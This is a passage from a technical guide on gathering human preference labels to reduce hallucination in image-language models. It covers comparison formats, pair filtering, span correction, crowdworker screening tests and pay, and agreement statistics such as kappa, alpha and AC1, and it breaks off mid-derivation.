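Even the best alpha in the table is low. Tang and colleagues point out that the average ranking of the four models was far more reliable than the judgements of single summaries. That is enough for someone who wants to know which model is best, but it helps less with training a reward model, because the training data consist of single judgements. The version with the graded gap also used a new scoring method that took account of the competing summaries, so part of its gain may come from the scoring rather than the format.

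Tang and colleagues left out plain pairwise comparison because of its cost. The number of judgements needed to compare every item with every other grows with the square of the number of items. Four summaries make six pairs, and one best-worst choice orders five of them in two clicks, leaving only the middle two summaries unordered. A block of five articles cost $5 and took about 20 minutes, which gives 25 ordered pairs at 20 cents each. The pairs are not independent, however, since a mistake about the best summary can put three of them in the wrong order.

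This objection about cost doesn't apply to the usual way of collecting preference pairs, where each prompt has only two outputs and one comparison is enough. But because of it, the study has no result for the format that LLaVA-RLHF and most similar projects used.

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) did test that format, but on Chinese paintings. Fifteen experts rated 150 paintings from 1 to 5 and also compared them in pairs, with ties allowed. The experts' rankings agreed more closely when based on comparisons than on ratings (0.795 against 0.697 on Kendall's W, where 1 means identical rankings). The experts made over ten times as many comparisons as ratings, but the advantage remained when the researchers equalised the numbers. Since the same people judged the same paintings in both formats, the format is the likely cause.

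Spotting an invented object, unlike judging a painting, is mostly not a matter of taste. Zhao and colleagues cite a more relevant result from machine translation, where annotators agreed more when they compared translations side by side than when they marked errors in each one. They also cite a finding that ratings and rankings from the same annotators conflict on a substantial fraction of items. So changing the question format can change the labels themselves as well as how noisy they are.

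### Which pairs to label

Paying labellers to compare two outputs that say the same thing in different words wastes money. A developer can remove many such pairs automatically by measuring the edit distance between the outputs (the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other) and how similar they are in meaning. A third filter balances the lengths so that neither the longer nor the shorter output is usually the better one.

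The first two filters need care when the labels are for hallucination. "A man beside a red car" and "a man beside a blue car" are nearly identical by both measures, so a general-purpose filter would probably discard the pair. But the pair is ideal for hallucination labels because the two outputs differ only in one checkable fact, and the label can't reflect anything else. It would be better to discard pairs that make the same claims, however different the wording, and to keep near-identical pairs that disagree on a fact.

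Length has to be balanced across the whole collection. If short descriptions win most of the comparisons because they make fewer claims, the reward model can do well just by scoring short descriptions higher. Including pairs in which the longer output is more accurate breaks this link between length and winning. Discarding every pair with unequal lengths would go too far, because the reward model will later have to score outputs of all lengths.

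A comparison can't penalise a mistake that both outputs share, which is more likely when they come from the same model. Outputs from different models share fewer mistakes but also differ in style, which labellers and reward models can respond to instead. For exam questions with known answers, Yasunaga and colleagues generated ten responses from one model and paired a response that reached the right answer with one that didn't, so that the two would differ in correctness and not style. They dropped the 20% of questions on which all ten responses were right or all ten were wrong. Experts then read the reasoning in the responses with right answers and rejected 40% of the samples because it contained flaws, so a right final answer doesn't reliably mean that the text before it is free of false statements.

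The choice of prompts also affects how many errors labellers can find. Long descriptions contain more errors but take the longest to label. In the pool from which Zhang and colleagues drew their image questions, 84% called for short answers and 12% for long ones. They raised the share of long ones to about 40%.

An experiment without human labels shows how much the choice of pairs can matter. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), a small reward model learned to score captions from the web above altered versions of the same captions. Two copies, trained on different halves of the altered captions, tied on a standard benchmark for reward models but differed by 6.4 percentage points in judging hallucination. Retraining the reward model on outputs from the model to be improved, labelled by an automatic checker, reduced that model's invented objects by 5.1 points, even though the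 reward model's scores fell on every benchmark. Pairs for crowdworkers should probably also contain the kinds of mistakes that the developer's own model makes, and a general benchmark may not show whether they do.

### Labelling parts of an output

Two long answers often have different strengths and errors, and Yu and colleagues found that labellers usually can't agree on which is better overall. In their RLHF-V project, people corrected single answers instead. Each original and its corrected version formed a preference pair that differed only where the original was wrong.

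Yu and colleagues collected about 1,400 corrected answers from Muffin, an image model. The answers averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrections, so the collection contains roughly 3,700 corrections, which gives a better idea of the labour than the number of answers. About 41% of the corrections concerned objects, 20% positions and 17% numbers. They trained the model directly on the pairs of original and corrected answers, without a reward model, and gave the corrected words five times the weight of the rest.

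Their headline result, a 34.8% reduction in hallucination, counts only hallucinated objects. Out of 146 test answers, the number with a hallucinated object fell from 49 to 32. The number with a hallucination of any kind fell from 109 to 81, a reduction of about a quarter. Half of that reduction came from extra training on VQAv2, an existing collection of questions about images with answers written by people. This training didn't use the corrections, and it alone brought the number down to 95. It didn't reduce the number with hallucinated objects, so most of that drop came from the corrections. The special weighting made little difference, since ordinary training on the same pairs left 84 answers with a hallucination instead of 81.

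When people correct outputs instead of choosing between them, they may add details that the model can't make out. The LLaVA-RLHF team chose not to collect written answers for this reason. Yu and colleagues saw a similar problem when they trained their improved model on 1,200 detailed descriptions by GPT-4V, a stronger model. Their model then mentioned 1.8 times as many objects, and the share of its answers with a hallucination rose from 55.5% to 75.3%. Labellers who correct text should therefore change what is false and avoid adding detail.

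For the M-HalDetect dataset, Gunjal and colleagues had people mark spans of text without rewriting them. The model InstructBLIP generated the dataset's 16,000 descriptions of 4,000 photographs. Ten labellers marked each passage as accurate, inaccurate or analysis, with "unsure" as a last resort. Analysis covered interpretation that the picture can't confirm, such as a remark that a street scene captures the vibrancy of urban life. To save time, labellers could leave some words unmarked. These counted as accurate, so errors that labellers overlooked were recorded as correct.

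Keeping analysis as a separate category gave the best results. When the researchers' reward model picked the best of 64 descriptions, the share of inaccurate words fell from 29% to 13%, a reduction of 55%. Training InstructBLIP directly on the spans reduced it by 41%. People checked these results on only 50 photographs. A reward model that treated analysis as accurate gave it very high scores, so choosing outputs by those scores would have favoured vague commentary over description. Treating analysis as an error didn't help either. InstructBLIP often ended a description with a sentence of commentary, and the researchers suspect that discouraging this sentence made the model continue and hallucinate more.

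Unlike a single choice, marked spans also let the developer decide after labelling whether to compare error counts or error rates. The developer can calculate both from the same marks, and can also apply a rule about severity if labellers record the type of error.

Although 200 of Yu and colleagues' corrected answers did about as well as 2,200 LLaVA-RLHF labels, this doesn't establish that small units are better. The two sets also differed in whose mistakes they addressed, who did the labelling and what instructions the labellers had. Each correction supplied new text written by a person, and the 200 answers contain about 530 corrections, each of which takes more work than choosing between two replies.

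M-HalDetect's reward model classified 79% of sentences correctly, and LLaVA-RLHF's reward model matched the labellers on 65% of pairs. These figures don't show which labelling format works better, because judging one sentence and comparing two whole replies are different tasks. A fair test would give the same outputs to the same labellers in both formats, pay for the same number of hours in each, and train the same model on each set of labels.

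## Recruiting labellers and testing them before they start

Even with good instructions and well-chosen pairs, labels will be poor if the labellers can't find the errors or don't look for them. Developers usually select labellers in several steps. They use filters on the crowdwork platform to limit who can take the task. They then train labellers with worked examples and give them a qualification test of questions with known answers, which they must pass before starting paid labelling. Some developers add a longer trial to find out who will keep labelling.

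Choosing one poor labeller can add many wrong labels, because a few people often do most of the work. LLaVA-RLHF's busiest labeller labelled 4,006 items. At 70% accuracy, that person would have produced about 800 more wrong labels than at 90%.

### Platform filters

The usual filters are a worker's approval rate, number of approved tasks and country. In their study of news summaries, Tang and colleagues required an approval rate of at least 98%, at least 500 approved tasks, and residence in one of five English-speaking countries. The 350 workers they recruited still agreed poorly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.31 at best.

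In *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing*, Kummerfeld (2021) tested how well Mechanical Turk workers' records predict the quality of their work, using 15 groups of about 15 people, divided by approval rate and number of approved tasks. In one task, workers read a 244-word document and marked every mention of two people or things, which takes the same kind of close reading as looking for hallucinations. In every group with an approval rate below 99%, fewer than a quarter of the workers scored above 80 out of 100. Among workers at 99% or above, those with more approved tasks did better.

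Kummerfeld then recruited 92 more workers with at least 99% approval and 1,000 approved tasks, and 60 of them scored 80 or more. About a third of the workers who passed this strict filter were therefore unsuitable. In a second task, judging the sentiment of short texts, workers below 99% approval again did worse, but quality did not rise steadily with experience. The groups were small, so some of the differences between neighbouring groups are probably due to chance.

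### What the platforms offer in 2026

Most of the published evidence on screening comes from Mechanical Turk, which stopped taking new customers on 30 July 2026 and has since closed. The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"* reports that Amazon closed two related labelling services, SageMaker Ground Truth and Augmented AI, to new customers on the same day. Mint's *Amazon shuts down Mechanical Turk* cites an organiser at Turkopticon, a workers' advocacy group, who saw more and more workers move to rival sites. The older results may therefore still apply to some workers on those sites, though the sites screen them differently.

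Prolific, a British platform that began with academic surveys, has the most detailed public rules. Its filters include approval rate, country and language, and Prolific's *How do I choose who takes my study?* describes another that sets a minimum and maximum number of past submissions. Prolific verifies age and country of residence and calculates approval rates from activity on the site, but most other filters rely on participants' own answers. It does not guarantee that participants are fluent in English, so a developer who needs fluent readers has to filter for fluency and should probably test reading as well.

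Prolific also sells access to people who have already passed a skills test. According to Prolific's *Participants skilled at AI tasks*, its fact-checkers had to find factual errors in a text, highlight them and give references that prove them wrong. The "comparative reasoning" group had to choose the best of several AI answers and justify the choice. Labelling hallucinations in text needs both skills. Prolific says that people in the broader group of "AI taskers" first take a general exam in verbal comprehension, pattern recognition and problem solving, and only those who pass take the AI tests.

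Prolific's image annotators need experience of image annotation tasks on the platform, but they don't take a test. A developer who wants labels like LLaVA-RLHF's, which compare descriptions of photographs, therefore can't assume that anyone has checked whether these annotators notice when a description mentions an object that isn't in the photograph.

The ready-made pools seem to contain few inattentive people. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) recruited 424 of Prolific's fact-checkers with an approval rate of at least 80%, and excluded the four who failed any of three attention checks mixed into the work. Anyone who reads the page can answer an attention check, so this result doesn't show how many of the other 420 could judge a difficult pair correctly.

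### Training with examples

Applicants need training before the test, or they may fail because they misunderstood the task. *A Needle in a Haystack*, by Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022, not the MM-RLHF team), describes thorough training for Mechanical Turk workers who were to judge summaries. The researchers defined each quality to be judged, gave good and bad examples of it, and showed complete example judgements. Workers then had to summarise the instructions in writing, using their own words.

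Practice pairs are useful before a test of hallucination labelling. The applicant chooses an output, sees the correct label and the reason for it, and then takes the test on different pairs. The practice pairs should include the cases that the instructions settle by a rule, such as a short description with one error against a long one with two. Applicants can't guess such a rule, and a test that penalises them for not knowing it would reject capable people.

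Someone who didn't write the examples should work through them without seeing the labels. This check would probably have caught the mislabelled example in the LLaVA-RLHF paper.

### What a short test can detect

Suppose each test question has two possible answers and a labeller has the same chance $p$ of getting each one right. If the test has $n$ questions and a pass mark of $m$, the probability of passing is

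$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{k=m}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Each term is the probability of getting exactly $k$ questions right, and the sum runs over all passing scores. For someone guessing on five questions, there are 32 equally likely patterns of right and wrong answers. One pattern has all five answers right and five patterns have exactly four right, so a guesser reaches a pass mark of 4 with probability 6/32, or about 19%.

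| Labeller's accuracy | 5 questions, pass mark 4 | 20 questions, pass mark 16 | 20 questions, pass mark 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 19% | 0.6% | 0.02% |
| 70% | 53% | 24% | 4% |
| 90% | 92% | 96% | 68% |

The first two tests both require 80% correct answers, but the longer one is much better at distinguishing good labellers from poor ones. The five-question test, the length LLaVA-RLHF used, removes most guessers but passes half of the people who are right only 70% of the time. Raising the pass mark of the longer test to 18 removes nearly all of the 70% group, but also a third of the people who are right 90% of the time. That can still be worthwhile if applicants are plentiful and cheap to test.

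The effect on the labels depends on who applies. If 40 of 100 applicants guess, 40 are right 70% of the time and 20 are right 90% of the time, their average accuracy is 66%. About 47 of them pass the five-question test, with an average accuracy of 75%, and seven or eight of those are guessers. About 29 pass the 20-question test with a pass mark of 16, with an average accuracy of 83%, and hardly any are guessers.

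Retakes make it much easier to pass by guessing. A guesser who can take three different five-question tests has a 46% chance of passing at least one. Even an honest score on 20 questions is imprecise. Someone who gets 16 right could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere between 58% and 92%, so a test of this length can exclude weak labellers but can't rank those who pass.

### Choosing the test questions

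The calculation assumes that all the questions are equally hard for a given labeller. This is false for the labellers who could do the most harm, those who judge ordinary pairs well but are fooled by a confident tone. Such a labeller might be right on 90% of ordinary pairs but only 30% of pairs in which the false statement is worded confidently. On a test of 20 ordinary pairs with a pass mark of 16, this labeller would pass 96% of the time, as often as someone who is right on 90% of both kinds of pair.

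If five of the 20 pairs contain confident falsehoods, the labeller's chance of passing falls to 38%. Also requiring the labeller to get at least four of those five right lowers it to 3%. A labeller who is right 90% of the time on every kind of pair still has an 89% chance of meeting both requirements.

Here is one way to fill a 20-question test for photograph descriptions:

| Kind of pair | Number | What it tests |
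|---|---|---|
| One description has an error that takes a careful look to find | 6 | Whether the labeller checks the picture |
| The worse description is longer and states its error confidently | 5 | Whether style sways the labeller |
| The longer description is accurate and the shorter one is not | 3 | Whether the labeller simply picks the shorter one |
| Both have errors, but one has more | 3 | Whether the labeller stops at the first error |
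| Both have the same number of errors, or none | 3 | Whether the labeller follows the rule on ties |

The errors in the first row need to be clear once found but easy to miss on a quick reading. A description that mentions three bicycles when the picture shows four is about right. Adding an elephant to the description of a kitchen photograph is too easy, because people who barely look will catch it, and a dispute about whether a jacket is navy or black is too hard, because careful people will disagree. The developer can run a pilot with a few colleagues to find and drop the pairs that everybody gets right and those that split the careful readers.

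The better description should appear on the left about as often as on the right. This plan has 17 pairs that aren't ties, so eight should have it on one side and nine on the other. Someone who always clicks the same side then scores no more than nine. Ties also make guessing harder by adding a third answer, but only if there are enough of them that applicants can't safely ignore it. With a single tie among 20 pairs, a labeller who never marks one loses at most one point.

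The test pairs should come from the model whose outputs the labellers will later compare, because a test that uses another model's outputs may select people who are good at spotting that other model's mistakes. Giving each applicant a different 20 pairs from a bank of perhaps 60 limits the damage if answers leak. Crowdworkers share advice on public forums, where answers could spread, and Kummerfeld drew on several of these forums for his estimates.

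Chatbots are now a bigger worry than leaked answers. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* cites a 2023 study in which up to 46% of the platform's workers used AI to complete their tasks. A labeller who puts both outputs into a chatbot may well pass the test and then be paid human rates for the chatbot's labels. If many labellers use the same chatbot, they will also share its errors. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* disabled copying and pasting, which makes using a chatbot slower, but labellers can still photograph the screen.

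### From 200 workers to 12

Zhang and colleagues tested the whole sequence on 200 Mechanical Turk workers, in four rounds of 50. The workers all lived in the United States and had more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%. After the training, each worker read three documents, each with one summary, and answered six yes-or-no questions about each summary. One question was whether all the information in the summary came from the document. The researchers compared the answers with their own. As an attention check, the last document came with a highlighted instruction to ignore the task and choose particular answers.

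| Stage | Workers left |
|---|---|
| Started the test, having met the platform filters | 200 |
| Passed the attention check | 138 |
| Also made no more than one mistake | 26 |
| Finished the longer trial | 12 |

Inattention explains only part of the losses. The attention check removed 62 people, but another 112 passed it and made two or more mistakes. Some of them may have been good labellers. If all 18 answers counted, a person who is right 90% of the time has a 55% chance of making two or more mistakes.

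In the trial, the remaining 26 people had to score 40 more summaries, in ten batches, for how well they captured the most important points of an article. This took about an hour. Seven people never completed a batch and another seven dropped out later. The trial only required people to finish, and one of the 12 who did had submitted most batches in less time than it takes to read the article. Leaving this person out raised alpha from 0.40 to 0.45. A developer who runs such a trial should also check people's speed and answers.

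The researchers then gave the 12 selected workers a different task, comparing 120 summaries with reference summaries in 30 batches of four. Workers scored from 1 to 5 how much of each summary's information also appeared in the reference, and how much of the reference's information appeared in the summary. The first score is close to a hallucination check. All 12 accepted the task, and the eight who finished it within a week reached an alpha of 0.53 on the two scores combined. A group of 276 workers who had passed only the platform filters reached 0.08 on the same task.

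That is a very large difference, though the test may not account for all of it. The selected workers each did all 30 batches, which gave them time to settle into a consistent way of scoring, while the others averaged two batches each.

### Filtering afterwards instead

A developer could let everyone work without a test and throw out the bad labels later. Zhang and colleagues tried several ways of doing this with the 276 unselected workers. Removing people who had worked faster than the expected reading time or had done fewer than three batches left 25 workers and barely changed alpha. Next they divided the 20 workers on each batch into groups of five and used each group's median score, which raised alpha to 0.19.

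The best results came from MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation), a statistical model that estimates each worker's reliability from all the workers' answers, without an answer key. The researchers kept only workers whose estimated reliability was above a threshold.

| Workers used | Batches covered | Workers per batch | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 276 unselected workers | 30 of 30 | 20 | 0.08 |
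| MACE, threshold 0.5 (19% kept) | 30 of 30 | 2.4 | 0.38 |
| MACE, threshold 0.6 (16% kept) | 27 of 30 | 1.9 | 0.47 |
| MACE, threshold 0.7 (8% kept) | 18 of 30 | 1.2 | 0.75 |
| Eight workers selected beforehand | 30 of 30 | 8 | 0.53 |
| Eight workers from CloudResearch | 30 of 30 | 8 | 0.51 |

MACE matched or beat selecting workers beforehand only at thresholds that left some batches with no labels, though the researchers had paid for every batch. It also tends to keep workers who agree with each other, which by itself raises alpha somewhat. Workers from CloudResearch, a company that vets crowdworkers, agreed with each other almost as well as those the researchers had found themselves.

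The team spent $514 on the test and trial, or about $43 for each of the 12 workers. That total appears to include full pay for all 26 people who entered the trial. Since they completed only 154 of the 260 batches, the actual cost may have been closer to $35 for each of the 12.

On the later task, the researchers put the cost per worker at $27 for their own group, $31 for CloudResearch and $175 for MACE. The $27 appears to leave out the $514 recruitment cost, because eight workers at $27 come to only $216. Including recruitment would raise the figure to about $91, which is still well below MACE but above CloudResearch. The recruitment cost per task falls as the same people do more tasks.

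### Agreement without correctness

After finding workers who agreed with each other, the team checked whether those workers were right. The team drew 50 questions at random from the later task, had experts answer them, and correlated the experts' median scores with each group's. It also gave the questions to three OpenAI models.

| Source of the scores | Correlation with experts | 95% confidence interval |
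|---|---|---|
| Workers selected beforehand | 0.03 | −0.61 to 0.65 |
| Workers kept by MACE | 0.10 | −0.56 to 0.69 |
| CloudResearch workers | 0.08 | −0.58 to 0.67 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.73 | 0.18 to 0.93 |
| ChatGPT | 0.73 | 0.20 to 0.93 |
| GPT-4 | 0.83 | 0.41 to 0.96 |

A correlation of 0.03 is practically zero. Zhang and colleagues consider the workers' intervals too wide for any conclusion, and this is true of the intervals as printed, which range from a strong negative relationship to a strong positive one. But one would expect intervals this wide from about 10 questions. If all 50 counted separately, the interval for the selected workers would run from about −0.25 to 0.31, which would still include zero but would rule out close agreement with the experts.

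The experts agreed with each other about as much (alpha 0.52) as the selected workers did (0.53), but the two groups' scores were only weakly related. In one of the 50 questions, the reference summary said that chief executives who don't speak to the press are rare, and the summary under test read "Chinese entrepreneurs are a familiar sight". The experts and all three OpenAI models gave the lowest score, 1, for whether the second summary's information appeared in the first. The median score was 5, the highest possible, among both the selected workers and the CloudResearch workers.

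One likely reason is that nothing after the initial test rewarded correct answers. The trial rewarded persistence and used a different, more subjective question. The researchers suggest adding a correctness check to the trial. A trial on real comparison pairs, some with known answers, would select for the skill the task needs and take no more labelling time.

The results for GPT-4 make it harder to justify hiring people for this task. A model from 2023 predicted the experts' scores better than workers who had passed three rounds of selection, and models have improved greatly since. But the task was to compare short texts with each other, so the model had all the information it needed. The result may not hold for photographs or for claims that need a search. A model may also be worst at judging the hallucinations that similar models produce, which are the ones a developer most wants people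 to catch.

### Selecting people who agree with the researchers

To choose labellers for GopherCite, Menick and colleagues at DeepMind hired contractors through a public platform and had them pick the better answer from each pair in a quality set that the researchers had also judged. Those who agreed with the researchers on at least 85% of the set joined a pool of "super raters". The team enlarged this pool during the project and collected all the training labels from it.

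This method is easy to run and tests people on the real task, but it selects for agreement with the researchers, even where they are wrong. Suppose the researchers are right on 90% of two-answer pairs. A labeller who is also right on 90%, but whose mistakes are independent of theirs, will agree with them on only 82% on average (0.9 × 0.9 plus 0.1 × 0.1), which is below the 85% mark. A labeller who makes exactly the same mistakes as the researchers will agree with them on every pair, and so will score higher than a labeller who makes no mistakes, who will agree with them on 90%.

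The objection is strongest when judgements depend on taste, and the preferences that Menick and colleagues compared depended partly on how helpful and fluent the answers were. It matters less when labellers count false statements in a description of a photograph, because the researchers can defend each answer by pointing to the picture. They can weaken the objection further by asking applicants to name the false statement that decided their choice. If several applicants name the same error and the answer key omits it, the key is probably wrong and needs correcting.

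OpenAI had used a similar approach for InstructGPT, its 2022 model trained to follow instructions. It found contractors through Scale AI and the freelancing site Upwork, and compared candidates' answers with its researchers' answers on two tasks, flagging sensitive text and ranking several outputs by overall quality. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate prompts, and the researchers graded these replies from 1 to 7. Finally, candidates said which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. The researchers aimed for 75% agreement on the first two tasks and a grade of 6 on the third, but they did not apply these thresholds strictly and used their judgement to make the final choice.

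This screening suited a project whose prompts came from the public and could be offensive or distressing. It did not specifically test whether candidates could find a false statement. When the people hired later labelled the training data, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness. A developer who used the same screening for hallucination labels would be choosing people for their sensitivity and general taste.

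### Paying for the test

Every layer of selection takes up workers' time, often without pay. Platform filters also require hidden work, which Kummerfeld calls qualification labour. Many requesters on Mechanical Turk, especially those who paid better, accepted only workers with 5,000 or more approved tasks, so new workers had to build up that record on the worst-paid jobs. From workers' posts on Reddit, Kummerfeld estimates that this took a median of 2.25 months, or almost 200 hours at 20 hours a week. At the platform's median wage of $2.54 an hour, a worker would have earned about $500 in that time, compared with about $1,400 at the US federal minimum wage.

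Kauffman, who turned to Mechanical Turk in 2015 when an illness forced her to work from home, writes that she had no meaningful choice, though some people argue that workers are free to turn down low pay. She adds that the work was marketed to people in similar positions, such as carers and people with disabilities.

Kummerfeld's results suggest that requesters gained little from the highest thresholds. He concludes that they could lower the minimum to 2,500 past tasks, and even lower for some tasks, without much loss of quality. The approval rate was more informative, but he warns that relying on it gives more power to requesters who reject work unfairly. He also objects to unpaid screening questions at the start of a task, because workers who fail them get no pay for their time. He prefers a short paid task open to nearly everyone, followed by an invitation to those who did well.

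Prolific generally forbids removing people from a study that has already begun, but its *Can I screen participants within my study?* lists exceptions, including failing two attention checks and custom screening for criteria that the built-in filters don't cover. Prolific recommends putting custom screening questions at the start of the main study if the developer uses outside survey software that can send people down different paths. Otherwise, it recommends running a separate screening study, then inviting those who qualify to the main one. Prolific requires developers to pay everyone they screen, with a minimum of $0.14 for a questionnaire of a minute or less. For ordinary work, it sets a minimum of $8 an hour and recommends at least $12.

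Fair pay makes a thorough test much more expensive. Zhang and colleagues state that they followed fair wage standards, but their cost table lists $2 an hour for the qualification test, which paid $1 and so took about half an hour. At $12 an hour, each applicant would get $6 and all 200 would get $1,200, or $100 for each of the 12 labellers found, before platform fees and the trial. If the same share of applicants succeeded, finding 28 labellers, the number LLaVA-RLHF had, would cost $2,800 in test pay alone. That is more than half of what LLaVA-RLHF's whole collection cost.

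The developer can reduce the cost of testing by paying everyone for five questions and inviting only those who get at least four right to answer the other 15. For the 100 imaginary applicants from earlier, this cuts the number of paid answers from 2,000 to about 1,200. But it also lowers the chance that someone who is right 90% of the time will pass, from 96% to 89%.

Well-paid labellers still need to be tested. When Kummerfeld compared his two tasks, he found little sign that fair pay leads to better data, although Prolific tells its customers that it does. Workers finished the sentiment task faster than he had expected, and three of them reported earning between $22 and $51 an hour, far more than on the other task. Workers on this task with approval rates below 99% still did worse than the rest.

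## Measuring agreement between labellers

Once labellers have started work, the cheapest check on them is to give some pairs, called the overlap set, to more than one person and count how often they choose the same output. LLaVA-RLHF's 69% agreement rate came from such a check, but that rate can occur with good labels or bad ones, depending on which pairs were in the overlap set, how labellers handled ties and why they disagreed.

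### Building the overlap set

The overlap set should be a random sample of the task, because agreement depends heavily on how hard the pairs are. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (OpenAI, 2020) reported agreement ranging from about 65% for the weakest labellers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the best labellers on the easiest. The hardest comparisons were between two summaries from the same model, which is how most developers produce pairs for hallucination labels. An overlap set of hand-picked clear examples would therefore overstate agreement on the rest of the pairs.

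Most comparisons in that project went to a single labeller, but 10–20% of each labeller's questions came from a shared pool. Labellers shouldn't be able to tell which pairs are in the overlap set, or they may take more care over them. The busiest labellers' share of that set should match their share of all labels. One person supplied at least a quarter of LLaVA-RLHF's labels, but would have supplied only 4% of an overlap set to which all 28 labellers contributed equally.

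Labellers also have to work alone. OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other on 73% of one set of comparisons, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. Discussion can expose an error that one person missed, or one person can give in to the other. Either way, the 95% doesn't apply to labels that people produce separately.

The developer should choose a rule for ties before looking at the results. For example, two labellers might judge 100 pairs. On 70 pairs they both choose an output, and they choose the same one on 52. On 10 pairs they both mark a tie, and on the other 20 only one of them does.

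| Rule for ties | Calculation | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Count a tie as a third answer | (52 + 10) / 100 | 62% |
| Give half a point when only one labeller marks a tie | (52 + 10 + 10) / 100 | 72% |
| Drop every pair on which anyone marked a tie | 52 / 70 | 74% |

The summarisation project dropped comparisons on which either person was indifferent, which is easy to do but removes many of the hardest pairs. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) gave its annotators one option for equally good responses and another for pairs that were both bad or impossible to judge. This separates deliberate ties from cases where a labeller could not answer.

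### How precise the figure is

If two labellers agree on a share $P_o$ of $n$ pairs, the 95% margin of error is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{P_o(1-P_o)}{n}}$$

At 69% agreement, the 95% margin of error is about 9 percentage points with 100 pairs and 4 with 500. Reducing it to 2 points takes about 2,050 pairs. LLaVA-RLHF's labelling cost 33 cents per item, and at that rate a second label on each of 500 pairs would cost $165.

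The formula assumes that the pairs are unrelated. If several pairs share a photograph, a confusing photograph can cause disagreement on all of them, and the true margin is wider. The bootstrap, a resampling method, can allow for this. The developer draws photographs at random from the overlap set, with repeats allowed, until there are as many as in the original, and keeps all the pairs for each photograph drawn. The developer then calculates the agreement rate for this new set and repeats the process a thousand times. The middle 95% of the resulting rates gives the interval.

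The margin covers only the choice of pairs, and different labellers might agree more or less. *Collect, Measure, Repeat* (2023) points out that high agreement within one group may only mean that its members are alike. It recommends repeating the task with another group and measuring agreement between the two. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports agreement within each of two groups that OpenAI hired when it trained InstructGPT. Labellers who had passed OpenAI's screening agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and unscreened labellers from the same vendors agreed 77.3% of the time, so screening doesn't always increase agreement.

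### Correcting for chance

Two people who choose between two outputs at random will agree half the time. With more options they will agree less often, and with four the rate falls to 25%. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), OpenAI researchers picked the best of four outputs and agreed about 60% of the time, which is further above chance than 69% agreement on pairs.

Cohen's kappa, the most common correction, is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the labellers achieved:

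$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If one labeller chooses the left-hand output on a share $q_1$ of pairs and the other on a share $q_2$, then $P_e = q_1q_2 + (1-q_1)(1-q_2)$. When both choose the left-hand output half the time, $P_e$ is 0.5, and 69% agreement gives a kappa of (0.69 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 0.38. The same calculation for the researchers who chose among four outputs gives 0.47.

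Allowing ties also changes kappa. If both labellers choose left on 40% of pairs, right on 40% and mark a tie on 20%, chance agreement is 36%, and 69% agreement gives a kappa of 0.52. The LLaVA-RLHF paper doesn't explain how it counted ties, so its kappa could be 0.52 or some other figure.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed rate of disagreement and $D_e$ the rate expected by chance. For two possible labels and two labellers per pair, $D_e = 2n_1n_2 / (N(N-1))$, where $n_1$ and $n_2$ count how often each label occurs and $N$ is the total number of labels. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these statistics, praises alpha's flexibility. Alpha works with any number of labellers, with missing labels and with rating scales, which suits crowdwork because no two people label exactly the same pairs. Even for two labellers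 with complete data, alpha and kappa differ slightly, although James calls them equivalent in that case. Kappa estimates chance agreement from how often each labeller uses each label, while alpha pools the labels from both.

Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different estimate of chance. For two labels it is

$$\text{AC1} = \frac{P_o - 2\pi(1-\pi)}{1 - 2\pi(1-\pi)}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of all labels that fall in one of the two categories. If 95% of labels are the same, kappa's chance agreement is about 90%, since two people with that habit will usually coincide. AC1's is under 10%, because it takes a lopsided split as a sign that labellers are seldom guessing.

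| Situation | Raw agreement | Kappa | Alpha | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both labels equally common | 69% | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| One label used 80% of the time | 69% | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.54 |
| PairPref's check of requests | 97.75% | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.98 |

The last row comes from *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026), which tests whether AI assistants apply a user's remembered preferences only when they fit the situation. Two annotators checked 400 of the test's situations and marked whether the user's request was natural and answerable. One rejected three and the other rejected six, with no overlap, so they agreed on 391 (97.75%), all of them acceptances. Two people rejecting requests at those rates would agree on 97.77% by chance, so kappa is just below zero.

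Both −0.01 and 0.98 are correct. The annotators agree that nearly all the requests are fine, but on this evidence they can't agree on which ones aren't. Readers need the four counts behind the statistics to see both facts. When the same annotators judged whether the preference applied, they agreed on 99.25% of situations. This was only 1.5 percentage points higher, but kappa was 0.985 because both answers were common.

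Labels are likely to be lopsided when people judge one output at a time. In *PerHalluEval*, Hosseini, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) had three annotators check 8,000 Persian answers and summaries generated with AI models to contain hallucinations. AC1 was 0.89 for the answers and 0.91 for the summaries, and at least two annotators marked 97% of the items as hallucinated. But annotators who marked every item as hallucinated would have reached an AC1 of 1, so the statistic doesn't show that these three could recognise a correct answer.

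Preference pairs mostly avoid this problem. If the interface puts the outputs in random order, left and right win about equally often, and kappa without ties is $2P_o - 1$. Kappa then adds no information to raw agreement, though it makes comparison with other studies easier. The problem returns if most pairs are ties. James advises reporting a confidence interval with any of these statistics and warns that the usual verbal grades, such as "moderate" or "substantial", have no universally accepted thresholds.

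### From agreement to accuracy

If two labellers agree 69% of the time, their average accuracy is at most 84.5%, but a more specific estimate requires an assumption about how their errors arise.

The simplest assumption is that both labellers have the same chance $p$ of being right on every pair and that their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

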